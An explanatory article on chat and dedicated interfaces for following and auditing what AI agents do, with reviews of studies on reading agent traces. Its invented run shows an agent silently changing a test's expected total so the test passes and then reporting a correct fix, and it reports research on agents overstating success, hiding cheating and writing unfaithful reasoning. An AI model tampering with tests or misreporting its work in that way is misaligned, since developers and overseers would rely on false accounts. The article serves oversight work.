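# Chat windows and dedicated interfaces for following what AI agents do

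## What happens between a request to an agent and its result

An AI agent works on a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only writes a reply. When asked to repair a program or submit an expense claim, an agent opens files, runs commands, fills in forms and reads the results before it answers. Programmers were the first to take up agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of about a million agent actions sampled from customers who build on the company's Claude models.

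The person who made the request sees this work only through a display. Some products list the agent's actions in a scrolling chat or terminal window. Others have a dedicated interface with timelines, lists of files or a live view of the agent's browser. Comparing the two first requires knowing how an agent works, because that determines what there is to show.

### The agent loop

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or run a command itself, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness, does this for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call,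 a short piece of text that names one action, such as reading a particular file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs a line naming a weather function and the city. The harness runs that function and adds "61°, Partly cloudy" to the text, and the model uses this result to write its answer.

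Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version and continues from that, so the model may write its final message without the full text of what happened early in the run.

Some agents also hand parts of a task to helper agents, which work in parallel, and details can change when the results are passed back. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the cause of missing sound in an application. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, but the final report to the user presented that possibility as the established cause.

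Most runs are short. Anthropic put the median turn in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, at about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's newsletter, jellyfishresearch found a median session of about one minute. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Code, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Users did not intervene during these times, but they may have been watching throughout. They are less likely to watch throughout with the agents launched later in 2026. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, lists OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which all keep working after the user closes the application or locks the device.

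### An invented run

In this invented example, an online shop gives a 10 percent discount on goods but not on shipping. One of the shop's software tests, a small program that checks another program's output, covers an order with $40 of goods and $5 of shipping. The correct total is $41, with $36 for the goods and $5 for shipping. The test is failing, and a developer hands the problem to an agent.

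| Event | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks the agent to repair the failing test. | User's message |
| 2 | The agent writes a plan: find the error in the pricing code, correct it, run the tests. | Agent's text |
| 3 | The agent runs the test. It fails: the program returns $40.50 and the test requires $41. | Tool call |
| 4 | The agent opens the test file, where a comment states the discount rule. | Tool call |
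| 5 | The agent opens the pricing file. The code takes 10 percent off goods and shipping together. | Tool call |
| 6 | The agent writes that the discount should apply to the goods alone. | Agent's text |
| 7 | The agent edits the pricing file. The new code works out the right discount but never subtracts it. | Tool call |
| 8 | The agent runs the test again. It fails: the program now returns $45. | Tool call |
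| 9 | The agent edits the test file, replacing $41 with $45. It writes nothing about the edit. | Tool call |
| 10 | The agent runs the test. It passes. | Tool call |
| 11 | The agent runs all 212 of the shop's tests. They pass. | Tool call |
| 12 | The agent writes that it has corrected the discount calculation and that all tests pass. | Agent's text |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the behaviour in event 9 as "test-oracle tampering", which means changing the tests or expected outputs that decide whether code counts as correct. *ImpossibleBench* measures a wider family of shortcuts by giving agents tasks in which the written instructions contradict the tests, so that an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. Because this conflict is deliberate, the rates at which agents take shortcuts in the benchmark do not carry over to ordinary work.

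An agent may also make a correct statement, like event 6, and then not act on it. In the small experiments in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), some agents broke rules they had just quoted. Asking the agent afterwards is not dependable either. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, covered by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, every model tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it when asked.

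### The record, the account and the result

A display can show the developer three things. The software's record is the eight tool calls and their results, which the harness logs as it runs each call. The agent's own account is the text at events 2, 6 and 12. The final result is the state of the shop's files when the run ends.

According to the closing message at event 12, the discount calculation is correct, but the program now gives no discount at all. Before the run the shop undercharged this customer by 50 cents, and now it overcharges by $4. The message also states that all tests pass. This matches the record at event 11, but it is no evidence of a repair, because one of those tests now checks for the wrong total. The record is accurate, but nothing in it marks event 9 as a fault. To find the fault, a reader has to connect the new figure of $45 with the discount rule at event 4.

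People usually see a trace, which contains the agent's plan, stated reasoning, tool calls and their results. *Wink* (2026), a paper on correcting coding agents mid-run, defines the underlying data similarly, as a sequence of the agent's messages, its actions and the observations that follow. A trace therefore mixes the software's record with the agent's account, and the two deserve different degrees of trust. The stated reasoning may also be shortened. In Bolin's example from Codex, the harness receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning together with an encrypted block.

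*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' accounts of their work with the records of what they did. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. Event 12 covers a larger share, two of eight tool calls. The low average is partly unavoidable, because a message that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

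The other finding is more troubling. An agent's closing message tended to match its actions when it had kept to its plan, but when it had departed from the plan, the message implied a sequence of work closer to the plan than its actions had been. In the invented run, for example, the plan at event 2 was to correct the pricing code, and event 12 reports that correction but omits the departure at event 9. The measure is coarse because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, and it cannot establish why the message shifts towards the plan.

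Yang and colleagues checked the claims in 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 percent of the reports. "Unfaithful" covers claims that go beyond the evidence as well as claims that contradict it, so the figure does not mean that 37 percent of reports were false in substance. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had conceded after users challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated the success of the task, though the agents had often done real work and run real checks. In one case an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy status belonged to the previous version. Event 11 is misleading in the same way, because the check took place but did not establish what the agent claimed.

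In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched a larger set of 20,574 sessions, which includes most of SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118, of which 23 percent involved inaccurate reporting by the agent. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the objections became rarer overall, but the share that involved inaccurate reporting grew. The method counts only faults that a developer noticed and complained about, so if the developer in the invented run accepted event 12 and moved on, the session would add nothing to the total.

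These three studies share much of their data, and Claude Code produced 83 percent of the SWE-chat sessions, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. They also cover only programming. Still, they support checking an agent's account of its work, and a display that shows only the agent's final message gives the user very little to check it against.

### Following and auditing

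People look at a trace to follow a run or to audit it. Following means watching the run while it can still be changed. Auditing means checking, after the run has finished, what the agent did and whether it was right.

Someone following the invented run has to notice event 9 as it happens, or soon afterwards. The display has to show promptly what the agent is doing and which file it is editing, and offer a way to stop it. It also has to help the important action stand out, because events 7 and 9 are both file edits and may look almost identical on screen, though the developer asked for the first and would probably have refused the second. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it, would pause the run before event 9, but the user would still have to recognise what was wrong.

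Following what an agent does matters most when its actions cannot be undone. A developer can restore a test file the next day, but nobody can recall an e-mail that an agent has sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, and an audit of those actions comes too late to prevent the harm.

An audit has no such time pressure, but it has to be complete, and the auditor needs a way to get from each claim to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that interfaces link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and mark any outcome that no action verified. That would catch one of their real cases, in which an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. It would not catch the problem in the invented run, because the link from event 12 would lead to event 11,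 where 212 tests did pass. The auditor also has to check what changed between the failure at event 8 and the success at event 10, where the only edit is event 9. Comparing the files before and after the run would expose the same change.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an auditor could recover from different records of an agent's work. A language model used each record to answer 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 programming tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained. It scored 52 percent with the agent's accumulated reports, 74 percent with everything that appeared in the terminal, and 93 percent with the full record, which included the agent's reasoning. In one task, the agent found that a password change could, under certain conditions, cause a server error for a user on another device. Its progress reports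 did not convey those conditions, although the full record contained them.

More often, the reports mentioned the subject of a question but gave too little detail to answer it. Designers could not fix this by adding more brief mentions. The terminal text was also almost four times as long as the reports. A model reads all of it, but a person may not, so these scores measure what information each record makes available and probably overstate what a human reader would learn from it.

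Someone following an agent's run benefits from a short display of what the agent is doing now, but an auditor may later need the details that display leaves out.

### Chat interfaces and dedicated interfaces

A chat interface shows messages and actions in one scrolling sequence, in a chat window or a terminal. A dedicated interface is built for following agents and has separate views, such as a timeline, a graph, a file list or a live screen. It may also include a chat.

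A chat window and a dedicated interface can show the same underlying record. Codex exists as a terminal program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, and Bolin explains that all three use the same harness. In the terminal program, the harness turns the model's output into a stream of events that the display can use. Designers choose which events to show, how much of each to show, and how to arrange them.

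In a simple chat interface, event 12 would be at the bottom of the window, where the developer is looking, and event 9 would be a single entry higher up, between two test runs. A dedicated interface might keep a list of changed files beside the conversation. The test file would then stay visible after event 9 had scrolled out of view, though the developer would still have to wonder why it was on the list.

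Chat windows and dedicated interfaces differ in degree, and many products mix the two. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to what its users can see. A chat window can list the changed files at the end of a run, while a dedicated interface can put the same list in a tab that users rarely open.

An agent's work is hardest to show as a single sequence when helper agents share it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that work divided among them is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions", and the company is still exploring ways to coordinate it. If one helper had edited the pricing file while another edited the test, a scrolling log would have had to interleave their actions or reduce each helper's work to a single line, with event 9 hidden in one of those lines.

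## What chat windows and dedicated interfaces show

What designers choose to display affects whether the developer in the invented run would notice event 9, the silent edit to the test file. Makers describe many of these choices in their manuals, and researchers have compared interfaces by collecting screenshots.

### From event to screen

Claude Code is the easiest example to follow because its public documentation is unusually detailed. The program runs in a terminal and shows a scrolling conversation, which it also saves to a transcript file on the user's disk. The screen can show less than the file contains. If the program has replaced the early part of a long session with a summary, and the user later closes and resumes the session, the user can scroll up only as far as a row that reads "Conversation compacted". The earlier messages are still in the file, and Anthropic suggests asking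 Claude to look up a detail there. Claude then gives its own account of what the file contains, so a user who wants to see the original messages has to open the file.

Some events never appear in the main conversation. When the main agent hands a side task to a helper agent, the helper returns a summary. Anthropic recommends using helpers for work that would otherwise flood the conversation with search results and logs.

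The program then shortens what remains. It collapses long tool results until the user clicks on them. In the spring of 2026 it also reduced repeated calls to an outside service to a line such as "Called slack 3 times", an example from Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. A shorter view, called focus, shows only the user's last request, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the number of lines edited, and the final response. Event 9 would add perhaps one line to that count. Approval requests must stay visible because users cannot answer a request that the display has hidden. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, an analysis of competing terminal agents, describes a display that puts these requests in a separate layer, so switching between short and full views does not affect them.

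Claude Code lists its entries in chronological order. In its newer full-screen mode, still a preview, the user can open a panel beside the conversation that shows file changes as they accumulate. Clicking a collapsed entry shows the tool call and its result. This only links each action to its output, so a reader who doubts a claim in the closing message still has to work out which action supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend links that start from the claim.

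The controls are in the same window. Pressing Escape stops the agent and keeps the work done so far, and pressing it twice lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both to an earlier point. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent. According to Anthropic, the program delivers the correction as soon as the current tool calls finish, so one typed during event 9 would reach the agent after the edit but before it reran the test.

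In one optional feature, off by default, a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time and shows the user a short note about something they may have missed, such as a trade-off that Claude made without mentioning it. This second agent sees the tool results but cannot open files or run commands. It could flag event 9 in the invented run, but its note would be another model's judgement, and the developer would still have to check it.

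### What products show of a model's reasoning

Many models produce reasoning text before they act or reply, and a product can show all of it, a summary, or none of it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one that its maker has released for download, can display the full text because their own computer generates it.

Anthropic does not release the full text of its models' reasoning. Its guide for developers, *Thinking*, explains that a different model writes a summary of the reasoning, while the original is sent encrypted. Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default, so a developer who wants to show the summary has to request it. Another setting, still in testing, hides the reasoning but returns the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls. Anthropic says that summaries help prevent misuse and that leaving out the text lets the answer start sooner.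 As Bolin's example showed, Codex also receives a summary and an encrypted block.

Even the full text of an agent's reasoning may not match what drove its action. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), Feng, Kim and colleagues warn that the benefits of displaying reasoning depend on this match. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to the answers to test questions. In many of their settings, when a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time.

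Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reported more encouraging results for harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a task was so hard that the model had to write out its reasoning, that reasoning showed what the model was doing. Models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

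Replacing $41 with $45 requires very little reasoning, so event 9 resembles the first study's cases more than the second's. Both teams also read the models' own reasoning text, whereas a user who sees another model's summary of it may miss the sentence that mattered. Displayed reasoning can suggest what to check, but the tool calls are better evidence of what the agent did.

### The invented run on two screens

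A chat interface that collapses its entries might show the invented run as follows.

| Line on the screen | Event |
|---|---|
| The request to repair the failing test | 1 |
| The plan | 2 |
| Ran 1 test: failed | 3 |
| Read 2 files | 4 and 5 |
| The remark that the discount applies to the goods alone | 6 |
| Edited the pricing file | 7 |
| Ran 1 test: failed | 8 |
| Edited the test file | 9 |
| Ran 1 test: passed | 10 |
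| Ran 212 tests: passed | 11 |
| The message that the calculation is correct and all tests pass | 12 |

A dedicated interface might divide the same material among several parts of the screen.

| Part of the screen | Contents when the run ends |
|---|---|
| Plan | Three steps, all ticked |
| Timeline | Eight tool calls, with the two failed test runs in red |
| Changed files | The pricing file and the test file, each opening to show old and new lines |
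| Tests | Failed, failed, passed, then 212 passed |
| Conversation | Events 1, 2, 6 and 12 |
| Controls | Stop the agent, restore a file, comment on a line |

The chat shows the order of events more clearly. A failed test, an edit to the test file and a passing test appear on three consecutive lines, and that sequence reveals the fault. The dedicated view's timeline has the same sequence, but the test panel shows the results without the edits between them, so "failed, failed, passed" looks like ordinary progress. The plan panel makes the fault even harder to see, because the agent did carry out each of its three planned steps in some form and the ticks hide the extra step.

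Neither screen shows enough detail to establish the fault at a glance. The discount rule is in a comment that the agent read at event 4, which the chat includes under "Read 2 files" and the dedicated view shows only as a mark on the timeline. In the dedicated view, the developer can see the change from $41 to $45 with one click. In the chat, the developer can see the same change by expanding event 9, but first needs a reason to pick that line.

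The whole chat fits on one screen because it has only twelve events. Most real sessions are longer, which favours the dedicated view's fixed list of changed files. Each file name in the list also links to the edit. Neither design, as drawn here, links the claim at event 12 to the evidence for it.

Helper agents widen the gap, because a dedicated view can give each helper its own row and a single scrolling sequence cannot.

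The developer can stop the agent from either screen. To reverse event 9 in the chat, they would ask the agent to restore the test file. Such a request is easy to make when one file is wrong and harder when the problem is a few lines scattered over several files. In the dedicated view, they could restore the file themselves.

### Six patterns in 22 agent systems

Feng and colleagues looked for recurring features in the interfaces of 22 systems, which they took from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each system had to be publicly available or documented in detail, let a user interact with it continuously, act over two or more steps, and use outside software tools. Three of the researchers divided the analysis. They read papers, watched demonstrations and tried the systems where they could, then grouped their screenshots by function.

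The result was six patterns, each with difficulties of its own.

| Pattern | What the user gets | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace, during or after the run | The reasoning may be unfaithful; too little detail weakens oversight and too much overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | A way to interrupt the agent or take over its work | The system has to deal with actions already under way and undo recent ones safely |
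| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent captures less information | The system may miss sensitive material or interrupt too often, and a person told to watch may not pay attention |
| Custom rules | Rules for consequential actions and for when the agent must ask | Rules can be ambiguous or malicious, and the agent may nudge users towards approval |
| Editable memory | A view of what the agent has stored about the user, with the means to correct it | Stored details may be private or wrong, and developers may bury the controls in menus |
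| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent works in a sealed-off environment, and whether the seal is holding | Nobody yet knows which measures to use, and poor ones would give false reassurance |

The first two patterns matter most for following a run, and both appear in more than one kind of interface. The researchers found traces inside chats, next to the agent's cursor and next to the agent's work. Users could also take over in different ways. In OpenAI's Operator, they could take control of the agent's browser, while in Cocoa, a research prototype, they could reassign a single step of the plan from the agent to themselves.

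Operator normally took regular screenshots as it worked but paused them in watch mode. This protects a user's bank details, but it presumably also leaves an auditor without screenshots of the most sensitive part of the run.

The researchers give examples of each pattern but do not count how many systems had it. Of the 22 systems they selected, only Claude Code is a terminal program. The selection shows the range of designs in 2025 well but cannot establish which were typical. The researchers' purpose was to find features that regulators might require.

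### Layouts in current products

Claude Code has the plainest chat-led design among the large products. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, extends the chat format beyond programming to tasks such as preparing slides and spreadsheets, and can work on a project for hours. Users can follow its progress, answer its questions, redirect it and approve important actions from a phone or computer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), is vague about how much of each action appears on screen.

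Mistral, a French AI company, offers a similar agent, also called Work. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, users can see live progress, a to-do list, and the agent's reasoning and tool use. The agent also stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

In *Introducing the Codex app*, OpenAI said it built a dedicated interface for Codex because code editors and terminal tools were not made for directing several agents over hours or days. *Codex app features* describes the spring 2026 version, which groups conversations by project. One pane shows changes to files line by line, and a sidebar can show the agent's plan, sources, output files and a task summary. A developer could use the change pane to revert event 9, keep event 7 and comment on the line that was wrong. In July OpenAI merged this app into the ChatGPT desktop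 app, which now contains ordinary chat, ChatGPT Work and Codex.

Google's Antigravity, another tool for programmers, has the interface least like a log. Google (2025) launched it with a separate screen, the Manager, for starting and observing several agents, and with the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Artifacts are items the agent produces for the user to review, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. The user can comment on an artifact while the agent keeps working. Google has since made the Manager a separate application.

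Google is right that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, but some of its artifacts are better evidence than others. A task list is the agent's own account, so it has the weaknesses that Yang and colleagues found in agents' reports. A screenshot is closer to a record of the result. In the invented run, a screenshot of the shop's checkout charging $45 for the test order would expose the fault to anyone who knew the discount rule, while a written walkthrough of the repair could repeat the mistake in event 12.

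Anthropic has also built a dedicated interface for supervising several agents, called agent view, which runs in the terminal. According to *Agent view in Claude Code*, the company built it because people were juggling terminal tabs and keeping a mental list of what needed attention. Agent view gives each session one row and groups the rows by state, with the sessions that need the user near the top. Each row shows the session's name, its age and a one-line summary of its current activity, pending question or result. Pressing the space bar opens a small panel with the latest output or the pending question, where the user can reply. Pressing Enter opens the full conversation.

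According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, a small, cheap model writes a new summary for the row at the end of each turn, and every few minutes during long turns. Between updates, the row reuses text from the session's recent output, so a reader sees either a model's summary of the agent's work or the agent's own words. Helper agents within a session don't get rows. In the invented run, the row would probably end up under "Completed" with a green icon, since the agent finished without an error, and its summary would probably repeat that the tests pass.

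Anthropic tells users that they usually don't need to open the full transcript because the small panel is enough. That is plausible for deciding which agent needs an answer, but it is poor advice for checking whether a fix was right, because the panel shows a finished session's result without the steps that led to it.

### Adding review pages to a terminal agent

A terminal agent can also keep its log and send selected decisions to an interface better suited to reviewing them. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a free program that does this for Claude Code and similar agents. When the agent reaches a consequential step, it sends a proposal to a small server, which opens a page in the user's browser. The agent then waits for the user to approve the proposal, edit it or ask for part of it to be rewritten.

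The pages differ by type of work. An e-mail page shows the inbox and lets the user revise a draft paragraph by paragraph. A plan page shows each step as a card that the user can edit, reorder or delete. A code page shows a proposed change with an explanation and the affected files, and lets the user approve some parts and reject others. Other pages show the agent's memory and a trace of the run, with failed attempts highlighted.

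In the researchers' first example, they asked Claude Code to plan the training of a small image-recognition model. In the terminal, the agent asked which programming framework to use before the user could see the later steps. The plan page in the browser showed the whole plan, and the user added instructions to particular steps about how often to save the model and about keeping the processor busy. In another example, a user edited and approved an e-mail from a phone while the agent ran on a distant server.

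AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions that the agent reads, so nobody has to modify the agent's code. This makes it easy to install, but the review depends on the agent following those instructions. If the agent in the invented run had submitted event 9, the developer would have seen the change to the expected total on a separate page before it took effect. An agent that edited the test file without submitting the change would have bypassed that page.

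### The case for and against chat

People need to learn almost nothing to use chat, because they already know how to exchange messages. Chase (2024), in *UX for Agents, Part 1*, adds that chat suits software that often gets things wrong, since a user can correct it in ordinary words. Chase, whose company LangChain sells tools for building agents, also values being able to watch the agent's actions and results live. Typing lets users make corrections that no designer foresaw and built a button for. The Codex app and Antigravity, which are dedicated products, keep this advantage by letting users type comments on the agent's work.

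*Beyond the Chatbot*, a post on a Google developer forum, objects that an empty chat box makes users write precise requests and favours people with strong language skills. This objection is more about asking for work than about following what the agent does. A form with fields and menus would help someone file an expense claim but do little to show them what the agent did with it.

Chat windows make an agent's work hard to follow because everything arrives in a single stream. Zhuang and colleagues complain that terminal output mixes reasoning, tool logs and proposed actions, so users struggle to find what needs their review. The problem is worst for parallel work. Earlier evidence also scrolls out of view. When Anthropic added a search function to Claude Code's transcript, it advertised it as a way to find a command that Claude ran "400 messages ago". Search helps an auditor who knows what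 to look for, but the developer in the invented run has no reason yet to suspect the test file and so would not know to search for it. Chase concedes that chat is also awkward for long tasks, because few people want to sit and watch an agent work.

Comparing designs can show what stays on the screen, but not whether a developer would notice it and act on it, so it cannot settle which kind of interface works better. Zhuang and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations and ran no controlled study with users. The makers' manuals explain features but contain no measurements of whether people catch more errors with them. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same agent run in different interfaces and count the errors they miss.

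## Experiments on reading an agent's trace

How easily someone can read a trace depends partly on what they want to find out. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, developed the theory of cognitive fit in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results. The theory predicts that people solve a problem faster and more accurately when a display presents the information in the form the problem calls for. It also helps explain what researchers have found by showing people the same agent run in different displays.

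### Matching the display to the question

According to cognitive fit theory, a reader forms one mental picture from the display and another from the task. If the two match, the reader can work out the answer directly, with "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). Otherwise, the reader first has to convert one into the other, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely.

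Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested whether 128 business students performed better when the display matched the task. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces an example of their material, a year of bank deposits and withdrawals shown as both a graph and a table. Symbolic tasks required students to find exact values, while spatial tasks required them to judge relationships, such as whether the gap between two lines was growing. Students performed markedly better on the symbolic tasks when the display matched the task. They preferred tables to graphs, and Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the displays they want would do little to improve their decisions.

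An experiment with maps had a similar result. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people with a map made faster and more accurate decisions than people with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other.

None of these people were reading agent traces, but the theory suggests that a searchable log or a list of file changes should work well for finding one fact, such as the figure that replaced $41 in the invented run. A graph should add little, because the reader still has to open the right point on it to see the figure.

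A reader comparing branches in a scrolling log has to remember one helper agent's attempt while reading another's. A display that puts the two side by side removes that work.

Visible links should help most with tracing a cause. In the invented run, a graph could join the pass at event 10 to the edit at event 9 and the discount rule at event 4. But *AgentTrails* (2026), which presents a tool for turning traces into graphs, points out that agents' logs rarely record which step depended on which, so software has to work out the links afterwards. A graph that only joins each action to the next shows no more about causes than the log does.

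### VibeTrace: a graph against a terminal log

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a graph against an ordinary log. The researchers built VibeTrace, an interface for OpenCode, a coding agent that normally shows its work in a terminal.

VibeTrace shows the conversation in one panel and a graph of the run in another. Each user request has its own tab, which contains a card for every subtask or helper agent. Each card shows the total time and cost of its part of the run. Inside the card, icons joined by arrows represent single actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. A larger icon means that the action took longer, and the icon's opacity shows how much text the model processed. Failed actions are red. Hovering over an icon shows the action's inputs and results, and clicking on it takes the user to the matching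 place in the conversation.

The user can also fork a run by going back to an earlier action and continuing from there with a new instruction. The agent keeps the work it did before that point, and the graph shows the old and new branches together. One user had asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without asking. The user forked the run just before the agent began to build and told it to settle the design first. The new branch kept the earlier discussion of features. In the invented run, the developer could fork just before the faulty edit at event 7, keep everything the agent had read, and tell it to leave the tests alone.

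In another user's run, the graph helped locate failures but did not explain them. Two helper agents were researching different ways to build an interface, and the user opened three red icons in one of the two branches. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The others were a command that was too long and a call to a tool that the agent did not have. The user found the common cause, the lack of a tool for writing files, in the summary at the final step. That explanation therefore has the same weaknesses as other such summaries.

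Red also marks only failed actions. The edit at event 9 succeeded, so VibeTrace would not mark it red.

For the controlled experiment, Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question for each, about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. The 20 participants had all used coding agents before. In an online questionnaire, each answered five questions using OpenCode's terminal output and five using VibeTrace's graph. For each excerpt, half of the participants saw the terminal output and half saw the graph, so both displays were tested on the same excerpts.

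Participants gave 100 answers with each display, of which 95 were correct with VibeTrace and 76 with the log. They took a mean of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the log. Both differences are too large to put down to chance.

This is good evidence that people can answer questions about a short stretch of an agent's work better from a well-made graph than from a terminal log. It does not show which part of the design helped, because VibeTrace differs from the log in its arrows, colours, icons and grouping, and in how much text it shows at once. A log with the same colours and headings might have closed some of the gap. The averages also combine finding, locating and explaining, so they cannot show whether the graph helped most with tracing a cause, as cognitive fit theory would predict.

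The excerpts made the task easier than auditing a whole run, because readers didn't have to find the part of the session worth reading. The experiment also didn't test forking, so it doesn't show whether people would choose a good point to return to.

### AgentGUI: one dashboard against another

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dedicated interface of the same name for supervising several long-running agents. Its main screen is a cartoon office with a desk for each agent. Each desk leads to several views of that agent's run: a feed of its reasoning and tool calls, a chart of how it spent its time, a list of its files, and its terminal output.

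In the experiment, eight people read runs in which an agent either trained a program to classify medical images or improved the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. Each task had two runs, and each run lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. Each person read one run in AgentGUI and one in the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's own viewer, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run.

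Participants averaged 90 seconds per question and 93 percent accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the Hermes Dashboard. One participant got only half the answers right with the Hermes Dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84 percent with it, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed.

Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with the Hermes Dashboard, not with a chat window or a plain terminal log. The Hermes Dashboard is also a dedicated interface, with a browsable file directory and a tab for past sessions, and both products gave readers the same five kinds of information. The experiment therefore shows that dedicated interfaces differ a great deal from one another. The gap between these two, 55 seconds per question, is about as large as the gap between VibeTrace and a terminal log, although the figures are not strictly comparable because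 the runs and questions were different.

The results by type of question fit Vessey's theory well. Readers answered questions about how the agent had spent its time 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI, which has a chart for this, than with the Hermes Dashboard, where they had to work out durations from the times printed beside messages. With eight people, the statistical test that Zhao and colleagues used can give a result this strong only if nobody was slower with AgentGUI, so this finding does not depend on one or two unusual readers. Readers answered questions about the files the agent had produced 74 seconds faster with AgentGUI. They were also faster on average with it for the other three types, which covered the agent's overall activity, its terminal commands and its faults, but with so few people those differences could be due to chance.

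Participants had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information. These were reasonable ways to keep unfamiliar menus from distorting the comparison, but the directions also removed the work of deciding where to look, which is a large part of an audit.

Writing the questions was also difficult. Zhao and colleagues dropped one after finding that it had no correct answer, and they accepted additional answers to two others. They had these problems even though they had chosen the runs and had time to study them, so a user in a hurry is unlikely to establish every detail from a trace.

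### Tasks that suit the display

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports the largest improvement in any of these experiments, but the result is also the hardest to interpret. The paper presents a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a graph and colours each action according to whether it locates a fault, repairs it or checks the repair. Five people had ten minutes to complete five search tasks in a set of 25 runs. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 (8 percent) with a command-line viewer and 21 (84 percent) with Graphectory Viewer.

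Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised the tasks before using the graph. The tasks also suited the graph unusually well. One was to find a run in which the agent had repeated a command at least 20 times, and Graphectory Viewer merges repeated actions into a single point that the reader can inspect. Another was to find a passage of reasoning longer than 700 characters, and the tool draws a larger arrowhead for longer reasoning. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their result does show that a command-line viewer is poor for searching many runs for a pattern, but a user checking whether one repair is correct seldom needs to measure the length of the agent's reasoning.

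Merging repeated actions also makes the order of events harder to follow. In the invented run, the test runs at events 3, 8 and 10 use the same command, so they would share one point on the graph. A reader would see that the agent kept returning to the test, but would have to follow the arrows or open the separate steps to see that the test failed, the agent made an edit, and the test then passed. Graphectory Viewer's list of files, which shows when the agent viewed and edited each one, would make the edit to the test file easier to see.

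A simpler alternative is to keep the events in their original order and filter them. *Agent ATO* (2026) describes a display that draws a run as a row of small rectangles. Further rows each highlight only reading, writing or execution and leave the rest grey. On the writing row of the invented run, events 7 and 9 would stand out and keep their places in the sequence. So far, only two case studies illustrate the design, so nobody knows how much it helps readers.

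Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Trace*, asked five experts to rate a graph of a scientific agent's work, but did not test what they understood. The experts had the agent carry out seven research projects, mostly in neuroscience. On average, they rated the graph 4.29 out of 5 for usability, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw conversation, logs and code. These ratings are flawed, because the stated scale runs from 1 to 5 but the scores for the raw material include a 0.8. Even if the numbers were sound, ratings would be weak evidence, since Vessey and Galletta's work gives reason not to treat preference as performance. The same caution applies to *TraceView* (2026), a tool for labelling and drawing programming agents' runs, which was evaluated through a survey of five researchers.

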